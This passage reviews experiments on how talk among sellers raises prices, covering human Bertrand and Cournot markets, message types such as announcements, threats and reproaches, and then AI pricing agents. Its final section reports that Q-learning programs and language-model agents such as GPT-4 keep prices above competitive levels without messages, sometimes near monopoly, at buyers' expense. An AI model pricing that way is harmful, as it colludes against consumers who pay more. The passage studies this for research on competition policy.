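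Price-setters could see immediately that 100 was the best joint price, but quantity-setters had to work out, without a payoff table, that four sellers should make about 12 units each. Talking seems to have solved this problem. With chat, all members were within one unit of the best joint output in 67% of periods in groups of four and 49% in groups of six. This never happened in silent groups of either size.

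### Where cartels form

Economists usually expect collusion in markets with few sellers, and both experiments support this if tacit collusion counts. But firms that can already keep prices up by watching one another have little reason to form a cartel and risk a fine for talking. In the Cournot experiment, talking raised each seller's profit by about 7% in pairs, 54% in groups of four and 133% in groups of six. If the expected penalty and the trouble of organizing a cartel cost the group 500 per period, groups of four and six would talk but pairs would not.

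Fonseca and Normann ran a similar calculation on their own data, assuming that groups faced an expected fine equivalent to 50 points of price. Talking would have been profitable most often in four-seller markets. Most pairs would have been able to collude, either by talking or without it, and the share of markets where sellers still competed would have risen with the number of sellers.

This could explain a puzzle about real cartels. Posner (1970) found that a large proportion of prosecuted cartels were in industries that economists would not normally call highly concentrated, and a 2006 survey by Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between concentration and collusion. Industries with two or three firms may be missing from the records because those firms collude without talking. If so, investigators who start with the most concentrated markets may be looking for illegal agreements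 in the wrong place.

Larger cartels may be easier to detect because more people know about them, which would raise the expected fine in the markets where sellers gain most from talking. Fonseca and Normann accept that this argument is intuitive but know of no research that systematically documents it. They also note that if it were right, prosecuted cartels should be concentrated in small markets, and the records don't show this.

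Not every experiment finds that talk matters more as sellers are added. Waichman, Requate and Siang (2014), in *Communication in Cournot competition*, compared markets of two and three quantity-setters and observed more collusion with two. An earlier version, *Pre-play communication in Cournot competition*, also reports that communication had a larger effect on collusion with two sellers than with three. The formula above predicts the opposite for profits, with a gain of 613 for three sellers against 272 for two. These findings may still be compatible, because a group can move a smaller share of the way to the monopoly output and still gain more money. But another experiment that Fonseca and colleagues cite, by Normann, Rösch and Schultz (2015), found near-perfect monopoly outcomes when three quantity-setters could chat freely, so results for three sellers differ even when collusion is measured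 by closeness to the monopoly outcome.

### How often sellers talk

In both chat experiments, sellers could talk before every decision, so the results don't show whether a single conversation would have been enough to raise prices. Real cartels may not be able to talk that often.

In *How much you talk matters*, Lee (2020) varied how often sellers could communicate. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025 with Hoffman as coauthor. Sellers in groups of three submitted prices for 20 rounds, and the lowest price won the sale. Nobody could communicate for the first ten rounds, and every group converged on zero profit. For the last ten, members of each group could text one another before every round, or before every second, third, fourth or fifth round, depending on the group.

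Every group tried to collude once it could text. Only the groups that could text before every round kept their prices up, and their prices moved over time toward the level that maximized joint profit. Even groups that could text before every second round failed to keep prices up. *Bertrand_AI* (Lee, 2026) reran the experiment with LLM agents, using six conditions that varied how often the agents could communicate.

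One explanation is that if a seller undercuts the agreed price and the next round is silent, the others can't ask why or arrange a fresh start before choosing their next price. They can only match the cut or risk being undercut again. Lee concludes that cheap talk works only when sellers can continuously monitor or converse with one another. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of how often sellers talk from the effect of how much they talk in total. A group that texts every fifth round has only about two conversations in ten rounds, so it has less time to build trust. Lee's groups had also just spent ten rounds driving one another's profits to zero, which may have made trust harder to establish.

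Other results suggest that sellers don't always need constant contact. Fonseca and Normann found that groups that had chatted every period for the first half of a session kept charging high prices after the chat closed. Talking only before play can also be enough, if people can say what they like and have time to learn. Cooper and Kühn had people play a two-period game repeatedly, with changing partners. When people could send only a limited set of messages that didn't let them say how they would respond to cheating, collusion jumped at first and then quickly collapsed. With unlimited chat before the game, it declined at first but later recovered. An experiment that stopped after the first few games would have overestimated the effect of limited messages and underestimated the effect of unlimited chat.

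### Cooperation outside markets

Sellers in a market face a social dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone in the group does better if all cooperate. Psychologists have studied how talking affects cooperation in such dilemmas since at least Deutsch (1958), who found that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma if they could communicate beforehand.

Fonseca and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Balliet (2010), which pooled many such experiments to estimate how much communication changes average cooperation. Balliet found that communication increases cooperation, and does so more in larger groups, but acknowledged having too few large groups to test this thoroughly. The Cournot results fit this pattern, but the price-setting results fit it only up to four sellers. Pooling different kinds of dilemma can hide this difference, because how much talking helps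 a large group seems to depend on how one member's cheating affects the rest.

To compare experiments that use different units, researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the typical standard deviation within each condition. Psychologists usually call an effect above 0.8 large. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, chat raised prices in Fonseca and Normann's markets by about 2.6 standard deviations for pairs, 3.5 for groups of four, 2.1 for six and 2.2 for eight. The effect on output in the Cournot markets is about 1.9 for two sellers, 4.1 for four and 7.0 for six.

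These standardized effects are very large, but they aren't directly comparable with results from people making a single choice. Averaging a whole group over 20 or more periods removes most of the random variation, which reduces the spread and increases the standardized effect. The effect of 7.0 for groups of six is so large in large part because those groups were similar to one another. For buyers, the raw prices are more informative. In the six-seller Cournot market, talking raised the price from about 10 to 46.

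### Laboratory cartels and real ones

The people in these experiments were not executives, and managers might be more cautious than students or better at spotting a rival's bluff. Waichman and colleagues gave managers and students the same task. When participants could write freely, the two groups chose similar outputs. When they had to use standardized messages, managers colluded more than students by choosing lower outputs. In the earlier version of the paper, managers restricted output more than students overall, and communication widened the gap. Neither version gives evidence that experiments with students exaggerate how well business people would collude.

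Real cartels also have to last longer than an hour-long experiment. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, prices drifted down during the chat periods, although the trend was statistically significant only for groups of eight. Over the last five periods, the average selling price with chat was 91 for pairs, 63 for groups of four, 59 for groups of six and 39 for groups of eight. The gain from talking was still between 38 and 57 points, but a longer session might have reduced it further for the largest groups. The Cournot markets of two and four showed no significant trend over 24 periods, and output in talking groups of six rose very slightly.

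The experiments also removed most of the obstacles a cartel normally faces. Sellers were identical, demand never changed, and everyone could see what the others had done. Fonseca and Normann acknowledge that their markets leave out core problems of this kind. Buyers were simulated, so participants had no real customers to feel bad about overcharging. The measured gains are therefore better read as showing what talk can do under favorable conditions than as a forecast for a typical industry.

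Nobody in these chat rooms risked a fine or prison. The threat of punishment can stop firms from talking at all, but the experiments don't measure this effect because the experimenters decided who could talk. Fonseca and Normann leave open the question of whether firms would choose to talk. Several experiments on leniency programs, which reduce the penalty for firms that report their own cartel, include fines and let sellers make that choice. But they study markets with three sellers, so they don't show how the choice depends on the number of sellers. If firms talk anyway, legal risk might affect them mainly by making their conversations rarer and more guarded. If Lee's result holds more widely, forcing sellers to skip conversations could undermine a cartel even when the authorities never catch it.

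Participants may also collude because they guess that the experimenter wants them to. Telling people partway through a session that they can now chat is quite a strong hint. Fonseca and Normann chose free chat partly because restricting the messages could reveal the purpose of the experiment even more clearly. The Cournot experiment is less open to this problem because each participant saw only one condition, though a chat box may still have suggested cooperation to some of them.

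Selective publication is harder to rule out. Journals may prefer experiments in which talk has a clear effect, and researchers may not write up those in which nothing happens. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, found 114 articles published in major economics journals between 2000 and 2025 in which participants sent free-form written messages. Their search wasn't limited to market experiments, and a count of published articles can't show how many studies went unpublished. Even so, selection is more likely to have inflated the estimated effect than to have created it. Prices rose in all 24 of Fonseca and Normann's markets, and the Cournot experiment found large effects in a different country with a different kind of competition. Researchers have also published failures, including announcements whose effect wore off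 and Lee's groups that texted too rarely.

Evidence from a real cartel supports at least part of the laboratory findings. Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied the Sugar Institute, through which American sugar refiners communicated extensively between 1927 and 1936. According to Fonseca and Normann, the study found that refiners cheated frequently but were only rarely punished. The students behaved similarly. In 19 cases, someone undercut a group price of 100 without the group having agreed to a change. In eight of those cases, the group kept the selling price at 99 or above in the next period, often after discussing it. Neither group fits well with the simple theory that one instance of cheating ends a cartel for good. The sugar case can't show how much communication raised prices, because there was no comparable sugar industry in which refiners didn't communicate.

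## Which messages raise prices among human sellers

In Fonseca and Normann's chat rooms, students could propose prices, make promises, threaten each other or tell jokes. An experiment that allows all of this can't show which messages raised prices. Other researchers have restricted what sellers can send, in some cases to a single number.

### Announcing a price

In Holt and Davis's experiment, where the effect of announcements wore off, the three sellers took turns posting a nonbinding price, and each time the other two could only agree or disagree. Cason let each seller post one price in advance, which made no discernible difference. Letting them post as many as they liked for a minute had a slightly stronger effect, but it was still weak and short-lived.

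Cason and Davis (1995), in *Price Communications in a Multi-Market Context*, found a more lasting effect. Three sellers competed in three markets at once, and each had a cost advantage in one of them. In five sessions, sellers had two minutes to post and revise prices before their last posted prices became binding. Prices were persistently higher than in five sessions without this stage. Sellers also had an easy way to share the business, because all three earned the same if each sold only its four cheapest units at the buyer's maximum price. Cason and Davis couldn't tell how the posts raised prices, and saw little sign that sellers had developed a language for colluding. Harstad, Martin and Normann, in *Experimental Tests of Consciously Parallel Behaviour in Oligopoly*, report that announcements and price matching led to margins above the competitive level but below the level that maximizes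 joint profit.

Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, compared price announcements with no communication and with free conversation. They placed 242 students in 101 markets of two, three or four sellers. Total demand was 150 units minus the price, and buyers bought from the cheapest seller first. The competitive price was 54 or 55 and the monopoly price was 102. Each seller chose both a price and the maximum number of units it would sell, so a cheaper seller could leave some customers to a more expensive one.

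Each market lasted at least 40 periods. In some markets, sellers could not communicate. In others, each seller could announce one price before each period, and all announcements appeared at the same time. In the rest, sellers had 60 seconds to chat before each period. The table gives average prices in periods 21 to 40, with the price index in brackets.

| Market | No messages | Price announcements | Chat |
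|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 69.5 (0.31) | 79.5 (0.52) | 98.9 (0.93) |
| Two sellers with different costs | 63.0 (0.17) | 70.6 (0.33) | 99.5 (0.95) |
| Three identical sellers | 56.3 (0.03) | 57.7 (0.06) | not tested |
| Four identical sellers | not tested | 59.2 (0.09) | 93.4 (0.82) |

With three or four sellers, prices stayed close to the competitive level despite the announcements. Pairs with different costs charged more when they could make announcements, but they charged the same price only 15% of the time, compared with 9% without announcements. Harrington and colleagues think the higher average may reflect failed attempts to collude, since a seller that raises its price alone also raises the average. Only pairs of identical sellers seemed to coordinate better, charging the same price, above the competitive level, in 45% of periods with announcements and 18% without.

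Even for identical pairs, the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Five of the 12 pairs settled on high, equal prices, while five stayed near the competitive level apart from some unsuccessful attempts to raise prices. Because the results varied so much, the rise from 69.5 to 79.5 is not statistically significant when whole markets are compared (p = 0.27). Regressions that use every period's price do find a significant rise of 10 points. The evidence that announcements raised prices for identical pairs is therefore weaker than the evidence that they had little effect among three or more sellers.

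### Why conversation does more

Harrington and colleagues explain the failure with three sellers by pointing to what each seller must believe about the others. In a pair, a seller that announces a high price has to convince only one rival. With three sellers, the second may believe the first but doubt that the third does, and a single undercutter can take most of the sales. A seller that is 80% sure each rival will go along is only 64% sure that both will, if the rivals decide independently. In a chat, all three can confirm the plan and question anyone who hasn't replied. Formal agreement may not be enough, however, since Holt and Davis's sellers could agree to a price and the effect still faded.

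Sellers with different costs also have to decide how to divide the sales. In the unequal pairs, one seller could make 18 units at a cost of 10 each, while the other could make only 6 at that cost. Every further unit cost either seller 54. If both charged 102 and split the 48 sales equally, the low-cost seller earned 1,944 and the high-cost seller 1,416. To earn about the same, they had to give the high-cost seller around 60% of the sales. Sellers can't express such a division by announcing a single price.

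Seven of the 12 unequal pairs that could chat charged the same price, close to the monopoly level. Others used more complex arrangements. In one pair, the high-cost seller charged 82 but sold only 42 units, leaving 18 customers for its rival, which charged 90. Each earned 1,440. Another pair took turns staying out of the market. A third took turns selling at 145, far above the monopoly price, and earned little more than 300 each. Harrington and colleagues estimate that, compared with announcements, chat raised prices by 19 points for identical pairs and 29 points for unequal pairs.

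Real firms differ more from one another than these students did, but Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that announcements seem to have worked in some real markets, such as air travel. Airlines had years to learn what a rival's announcement meant, much longer than the hour or two the students had.

### Facts about the past and plans for the future

Sellers can also share information about what they have already done. Accurate sales figures can expose a cheater, whereas a statement about next month's output isn't binding and can't yet be checked. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2021) compared the two kinds of information in an experiment with 300 students in Hamburg.

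Groups of three chose how much to sell in each of three markets, and each seller had one home market. The price in each market was 74 minus total output, and units cost 2 to make. The competitive price was 20 and the monopoly price 38. For the first five periods sellers could supply only their home markets, and for the remaining 15 they could sell anywhere. After each period, some groups saw how much each rival had sold in each market, while others saw only the rivals' combined sales. Separately, some groups had a single three-minute chat between periods 10 and 11. The average prices in the last ten periods were:

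| What sellers saw of past sales | No chat | One chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' combined sales | 21.8 | 33.8 |
| Each rival's sales | 23.7 | 34.1 |

The individual figures alone raised the price about a tenth of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, while the chat alone raised it two thirds of the way. The effect of the figures was not statistically significant in these markets (p = 0.21), though it was in a version with four markets (p = 0.03). After a chat, the figures made no detectable difference.

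One reason may be that identifying a cheater can lead to a milder punishment. If one seller invades another's home market, the victim can retaliate in the invader's home market and leave the third seller alone. In these markets, each seller earned 1,296 per period from perfect collusion and 972 if all markets returned to competition. If only the cheater and its victim competed in each other's home markets, each still earned 1,152. Targeted retaliation therefore cost the cheater 144 per period instead of 324.

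The experiment doesn't rule out that past sales figures help some cartels. Even without individual figures, the student sellers could see that somebody had invaded a market, but not who. The lysine producers needed sales reports because they couldn't observe rivals' sales at all. On the other hand, the students' figures were always accurate, unlike the lysine cartel's.

The effect of the chat lasted until the final two periods, even though everyone knew that the market would close after period 20. Lee's price-setters, by contrast, kept prices up only when they could text before every round. The kind of agreement may explain part of the difference. Most groups that reached an agreement about their home markets agreed to stay out of each other's, and one student recommended this because it "is easier" than restricting output everywhere. When Freitag and colleagues gave sellers a single market,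 which they could not divide this way within a period, collusion after the chat was weaker and faded faster.

In theory, agreements to divide markets should be less stable than agreements to restrict output in every market. Rivals are tempted to undercut a seller that has a whole market to itself, so dividing markets requires a discount factor of at least 2/3, compared with 4/7 for restricting output. But in the experiment, profits fell more slowly after sellers agreed to divide markets. This difference was no longer statistically significant when Freitag and colleagues left out the single-market groups, so the safest reading is that agreements to divide markets were at least as durable.

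Two research assistants also classified the chat messages without knowing the hypotheses. In 68% of groups, all three sellers said they would join the same plan, and their prices then rose substantially. The other groups had the same three minutes to talk, but their prices rose only slightly. Some of this difference may reflect how cooperative the groups already were, since nobody assigned them to agree or disagree. Threats were rare, appearing in about a tenth of groups with several markets, and the assistants often disagreed about what counted as a threat.

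### Choosing from a menu or writing freely

Threats mattered more in Cooper and Kühn's two-period game, where only the threat of a low price in the second period makes it unprofitable to undercut a high price in the first. Two players who chose the high price in both periods earned 180 each. A player who undercut in the first period earned 144 in total if the other player responded with a low price, but 204 if the response was a medium price. Players changed partners after each two-period round.

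All 346 students played ten rounds without messages, and by the tenth only 4% chose high in the first period. One group continued in silence for another ten rounds. The others got one of four ways to communicate:

| Available messages | Pairs that agreed on a first-period price | First-period choices of high |
|---|---|---|
| Menu: a first-period choice for each player | 51% | Rose, then almost disappeared |
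| Menu: also second-period choices, depending on whether both followed the first proposal | 55% | Rose, then fell to 12% by the last round |
| Free chat before the first period | 98% | Rose, fell, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before both periods | 100% | Rose and stayed high |

The second menu let players state the threat that makes collusion profitable: "if you don't choose high, I'll choose low next time." Players made threats in 24% of pairs, compared with 18% in the free chat before the first period. But 90% of the threats from the menu were to choose medium, which is too mild to deter cheating, whereas every explicit threat in the free chat was to choose low. Players may have picked medium from the menu because it was already the usual second-period choice.

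In a follow-up, players could take turns sending several messages from the menu. They agreed more often but colluded no more than before, so being able to reply doesn't explain the difference between the menu and free text. Free text seems to have helped players collude partly because they used the same threat more effectively when they had to put it into words.

Cooper and Kühn estimate that receiving an explicit threat in the free chat made a player 26 percentage points less likely to break an agreement to charge high prices. Players who sent such a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, and those who sent a promise were 19 points less likely. Receiving a promise had no significant effect. The figures for senders can't show that writing the message changed their behavior, because players who already intended to cooperate may have been more willing to make threats and promises. The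 figure for recipients is better evidence of an effect, though threats were not randomly assigned. Cooper and Kühn adjusted for other messages and for how both players had behaved in the silent rounds.

Threats also can't explain why collusion jumped as soon as the chat opened, because players received only four explicit threats in the first two rounds with chat. Threats became more common later, as collusion recovered.

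Freitag and colleagues' groups colluded with hardly any threats, perhaps because they played with the same people for 20 periods. Everyone could expect that invading another seller's market would provoke more sales in response. Cooper and Kühn's players had only one chance to respond to a cheater, and their game had different payoffs, so the response may have been less obvious.

### Talking again after a breach

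Renegotiation theory predicts that talking between the two periods will prevent collusion in the first, because players will forgive any cheating. Players did often forgive it. After one player had broken an agreement to choose high, somebody proposed high for the second period in 89% of conversations, and in 64% of those pairs, both players then chose it. In rounds 15 and 16, players who broke such an agreement earned an average of 35 more over the two periods than those who kept it.

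Yet collusion was more common and more stable when players could talk a second time than when they could talk only before the game. Cooper and Kühn attribute this to verbal punishment. Of the players whose partners cheated, 73% told them off, often swearing. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Telling a partner off doesn't reduce the victim's earnings, so the victim can do it and still agree to choose high. If people want to avoid such messages, a second conversation can deter cheating even though it weakens the financial penalty.

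The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Fifty-six of the 76 players never received a reproach, and they broke only 2% of their agreements. But players received reproaches mostly for cheating, so those who never received one would include few cheaters even if nobody minded being told off. The other 20 players broke 49% of their agreements overall and 52% after their first reproach, so the reproaches did not reduce their cheating. Cooper and Kühn suggest that most people fear a reproach enough to avoid one, while a minority doesn't care.

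The menu results fit their explanation better. Cooper and Kühn added a second message to the menu version that let players propose a new second-period choice but not scold each other, and collusion barely changed. In a similar experiment with limited messages, Andersson and Wengström found that letting players renegotiate reduced cooperation. The theory may therefore describe price negotiations reasonably well but leave out the other things people write to someone who has cheated them. Cooper and Kühn caution that managers might feel less need to keep their word to a competitor, or care less about an angry message from one.

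### Vague talk, explicit plans and open refusals

Andres and Bruttel (2024), in *Communicating Cartel Intentions*, asked which parts of a conversation predict the prices that follow. At the University of Potsdam, 151 pairs of sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 10. The cheaper seller supplied the whole market, the competitive price was 0 or 1, and the monopoly price was 10. After ten silent rounds, both sellers said whether they wanted to chat. Any chat took place only then and lasted up to five minutes. All pairs then played ten more rounds.

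Andres and Bruttel randomly varied whether the chat opened only if both sellers wanted it or opened regardless, and whether sellers saw each other's answers about wanting to chat. Sellers also risked a fine. In pairs where the chat always opened, the fine depended on what the sellers wrote and charged, so they had a reason to be vague.

To classify the chats, Andres and Bruttel treated everything a pair wrote as one document. They corrected the spelling, removed common filler words and reduced the remaining words to their stems. Each word then received a weight in each chat:

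weight = times the word appears in the chat × log₂(number of chats / number of chats containing the word)

Words that appear in fewer chats get more weight. A word that appears in every chat has a weight of zero, because log₂(1) = 0. A word that appears in one chat out of eight counts three for each use, because log₂(8) = 3. A clustering program then started with each chat in its own group and repeatedly merged the two most similar groups.

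Andres and Bruttel used a program to divide the chats into two groups, then looked at the words that set them apart. One group of 39 chats often used words such as "agreement", "equal" and "profit", along with specific numbers, so they labeled it explicit. The other 35 chats contained smileys and vaguer words such as "high", but few of the relevant numbers, so they labeled these indirect. The program had no information about sellers' prices, so it couldn't sort chats by whether collusion had succeeded. Counting words can also make "let's charge 10" and "let's not charge 10" look almost the same.

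Across all the pairs, prices were about 2.5 points higher when both sellers had asked to chat. The reason could be that people who want to chat are more cooperative to begin with. The pairs whose chat opened regardless of their answers help to test this. Their average prices in the last ten rounds were:

| | Both wanted to chat | At least one didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers saw each other's answers | 8.84 (8 pairs) | 5.24 (21 pairs) |
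| Answers stayed hidden | 7.47 (9 pairs) | 7.28 (26 pairs) |

When sellers' answers about whether they wanted to chat stayed hidden, pairs in which both said yes charged hardly more than other pairs. The difference appeared when sellers could see each other's answers. Knowing that a rival wants to talk therefore seems to matter more than both sellers being willing, although this conclusion rests on only 17 pairs.

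The evidence on refusals is stronger. Among pairs that chatted even though at least one seller hadn't wanted to, the average price was 5.24 when both sellers could see the refusal and 7.28 when it was hidden (p = 0.01). Pairs that never chatted because someone had refused averaged 5.54, so chatting after a visible refusal didn't raise prices. Explicit plans didn't seem to change this. Five pairs that wrote them after a visible refusal averaged 4.97, while seven that did so after a hidden one averaged 9.14.

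Andres and Bruttel compare a visible refusal to a firm publicly distancing itself from a cartel, which European courts can accept as a defense. The comparison is imperfect because the sellers only declined an offer to chat, possibly for fear of a fine, whereas a real firm may have to object to a plan it has already heard. Sellers also knew in advance whether their rival would see their answer, which could have influenced their choice. But both sellers wanted to chat in a similar share of pairs, 28% with visible answers and 26% with hidden ones.

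Explicit language also predicted higher prices in Andres and Bruttel's study. Prices were 1.7 points higher with explicit chats than with indirect ones (p = 0.04), after accounting for whether both sellers wanted to chat and could see that the other did too. Indirect chats had no clear effect compared with no chat. These results fit Freitag and colleagues' finding that prices rose mainly when every seller accepted a definite plan.

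Neither result proves that explicit wording causes higher prices. Two sellers who already trust each other may be more willing to write "10 every round", and might have charged 10 after a vaguer conversation too. Randomly varying when chats opened was meant to help by changing how openly sellers wrote. But among pairs who wanted to chat and saw each other's answers, it raised explicit chats only from six of eight to eight of eight. A stronger test would change the wording directly, for instance by blocking numbers in half of the chats. Even then, people may use the remaining messages differently, as Cooper and Kühn's menus showed.

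### Message types compared

The table below lists messages roughly in order of how much they can convey, from least to most. Experimenters assigned the announcements, sales figures, menus and free chat, and decided whether refusals were visible. The rows on threats, promises, reproaches and explicit plans compare people who chose to write different things, so those effects are less certain.

| Message | What it conveys | Mechanism it serves | Measured effect | Experiment |
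|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price announcement | One intended price | Choosing a common price | Price index from 0.31 to 0.52 for identical pairs, but only from 0.03 to 0.06 for three sellers | Harrington and colleagues |
| Each rival's past sales | Who cheated, and by how much | Detecting and punishing cheating | Price index up by about 0.1 without chat; no detectable effect after a chat | Freitag and colleagues |
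| Proposal from a menu | A price for each player | Choosing a common price | Collusion rises, then collapses | Cooper and Kühn |
| Proposal and threat from a menu | A price and a response to cheating | Enforcement | Collusion rises, then collapses, because most threats are too mild | Cooper and Kühn |
| Visible refusal to talk | Unwillingness to cooperate | Weakens belief in a rival's intentions | Average price of 5.2 instead of 7.3, which cancels the effect of chat | Andres and Bruttel |
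| Promise in free text | The sender's own intention | Keeping one's word | Senders cheat 19 points less; no clear effect on recipients | Cooper and Kühn |
| Explicit threat in free text | A punishment severe enough to deter cheating | Enforcement | Recipients cheat 26 points less | Cooper and Kühn |
| Reproach after cheating | Anger or disapproval | Punishment without a price cut | Collusion stays high when players can talk again, but the link to reproaches is indirect | Cooper and Kühn |
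| Explicit talk about prices and profits | Which price to charge and what each seller gains | Choosing a price and believing the rival | Prices 1.7 points higher than after vague talk, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Andres and Bruttel |
| One free conversation | A plan that every seller can accept or question | Choosing a plan and believing the others | Price index from 0.10 to 0.77 for three sellers in three markets | Freitag and colleagues |
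| Free conversation before every period | Any of the above, with repeated chances to correct problems | All of the above | Price index from 0.31 to 0.93 for identical pairs; 0.82 for four sellers, compared with 0.09 for announcements | Harrington and colleagues |

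## How AI agents price when they cannot send messages

People who can't talk to each other seldom keep prices high when there are more than two sellers. AI agents that can't send messages often charge more than people do under the same restriction, but their prices vary greatly with the model and the prompt, and a high price doesn't always mean they are colluding.

### From lookup tables to language models

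Pricing programs kept prices up without messages before anybody tried this with language models. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge after each pair of prices in the previous round. The entry estimates its profit from then on, with later rounds discounted. After every round, the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

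new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry for the next round)

If the old entry is 6.0, the profit is 0.34, and the best entry for the next round is 6.4, then the new entry is 6.06. The program first chooses prices at random, then gradually shifts to those with the highest entries. Because each entry includes later profits, the program can learn that cutting its price now will reduce its profits later.

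Pairs of Q-learning programs settled above the Nash price, although nothing in their code refers to collusion. When one program cut its price, the other responded with cuts that faded over several rounds. When Tran and Yu repeated the training, the pairs reached a price index of 0.73. If one seller cut its price, the other responded in the next round with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller lost money overall. The programs also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, so they were reacting to any departure from the usual prices, not just to price cuts.

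Few firms could use such a program as it stands. Tran and Yu trained theirs for 2.5 million rounds, and competitors can easily exploit one. A language model arrives already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller's share of potential customers is

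share = e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither seller. Each unit costs 1 to make. With 100 potential customers, each seller serves 47 at the Nash price of 1.47 and earns 22.3 per round. At the monopoly price of 1.92, each serves 36 and earns 33.8, and the number who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27. A seller that cheats on the monopoly price does best by charging 1.66. The threat of a permanent return to 1.47 deters cheating at any discount factor above about 0.39, compared with 0.53 in the worked duopoly, so collusion is somewhat easier to sustain here.

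The agents never saw the formula. In each round, an agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past rounds, and its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the round before, which helped it learn. In a market with only one seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them.

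### How wording moved prices

Fish and colleagues told every agent that its top priority was to maximise long-run profit and varied the next few lines of the prompt. The profit prompt repeated this goal and warned against "actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each prompt, giving both sellers the same one.

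Prices over the last 50 rounds were above the Nash price with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.69, a price index of 0.48. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the most the two sellers could earn together.

Agents knew that low prices attract customers whether they had the profit prompt or the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues asked 20 new agents with each prompt, and all 40 answered correctly. But the undercutting prompt also encouraged risky or aggressive experiments, so the comparison can't show which words lowered prices.

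The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of the saved markets, replaced an agent's plans with a warning against price wars, and erased its insights. Its next price was higher by 0.039 on average, or about 0.09 on the price index. When they inserted a plan to undercut instead, the price fell by 0.038. Erasing the insights can't explain both results, so the content of the plans must have mattered. However, the effects are small next to the gap between these prices and the Nash price, and the agents mentioned price wars in only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences.

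Firms that use different prompts can still end up with high prices. When an agent with the profit prompt faced one with the undercutting prompt, both priced above the Nash level. The agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than its rival, and it charged less than it would have against a copy of itself.

Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to tell the agents that profit received sooner is always preferable, which in theory makes collusion harder. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, but the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, may have led the agents to consider it more.

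Wording also affected bids in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. When reminded that higher bids win more often, they bid almost the full value, and each earned 0.6% of it per auction. When reminded that lower bids mean higher profits, each earned 11.5%. Perfect collusion, with both bidding next to nothing and winning half the time, would have earned each 50%.

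In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tried the profit prompt on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The average price was 1.79, which corresponds to a price index of 0.70. If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, each would have earned about 32.5 per round, but they averaged 27.2. So in some markets, the two prices must have been far apart or well away from the most profitable level.

### More sellers and mismatched sellers

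*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* used the same kind of market with an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and stated the discount factor in the prompt. Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at a price of 1.80, which is 22% above the Nash price of 1.47. Two myopic agents, with a discount factor of 0, settled at the Nash price. Stating an explicit discount factor therefore made a large difference, whereas a general preference for early profits had made none in Fish and colleagues' experiments, although the two studies also used different models.

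With three, four and five patient agents, the paper reports prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. But it measures all of these against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, and the Nash price falls as more sellers enter. The last three columns below come from applying the demand formula to each number of sellers:

| Patient agents | Average price | Nash price | Price above Nash | Price index |
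|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

With the right benchmark, adding sellers beyond three still lowers prices, but five agents remain well above the competitive level. The figure for five understates their average price, because their prices never converged within 1,000 rounds and the paper reports the lowest price in the final round. By contrast, Harrington and colleagues' groups of three students who could not send messages had a price index of 0.03. Some of this gap may come from differences between the markets, since undercutting wins fewer customers in the agents' market than in the students'.

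The price of 2.00 for three agents is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, but it is also a round number and twice the unit cost. The agents might have chosen it because it was the most profitable price or because it stood out.

In theory, one impatient seller is enough to prevent collusion. A myopic agent ignores later punishment, so no threat can stop it from undercutting, and a patient rival has no reason to hold a price that the other won't. With one patient and one myopic agent, the average price fell to 1.62, still 10% above Nash. Most of that remaining markup may not have required collusion. If the myopic seller always chooses the price that maximizes its immediate profit, the patient seller can gain by keeping its own price high, because the myopic seller's best reply rises with it. Under the demand formula, the patient seller does best at about 1.63, and the myopic seller's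 best reply is about 1.54. These prices average 8% above Nash without any threat of punishment.

Unequal data also lowered prices. The paper's model explains why with a probability, ρ, that the rival notices a cheat. Cheating once is unprofitable if

δ ≥ gain / (gain + ρ × loss)

where the gain is what the cheater earns in the round when it cheats, and the loss is what it gives up in every later round if the rival notices. In the worked duopoly these are 450 and 400. The threshold is 0.53 if the rival always notices, 0.69 if it notices half the time and 0.92 if it notices one time in ten. To test this, the researchers hid the rival's prices from one of two patient agents. The average price fell to 1.58, or 7% above Nash.

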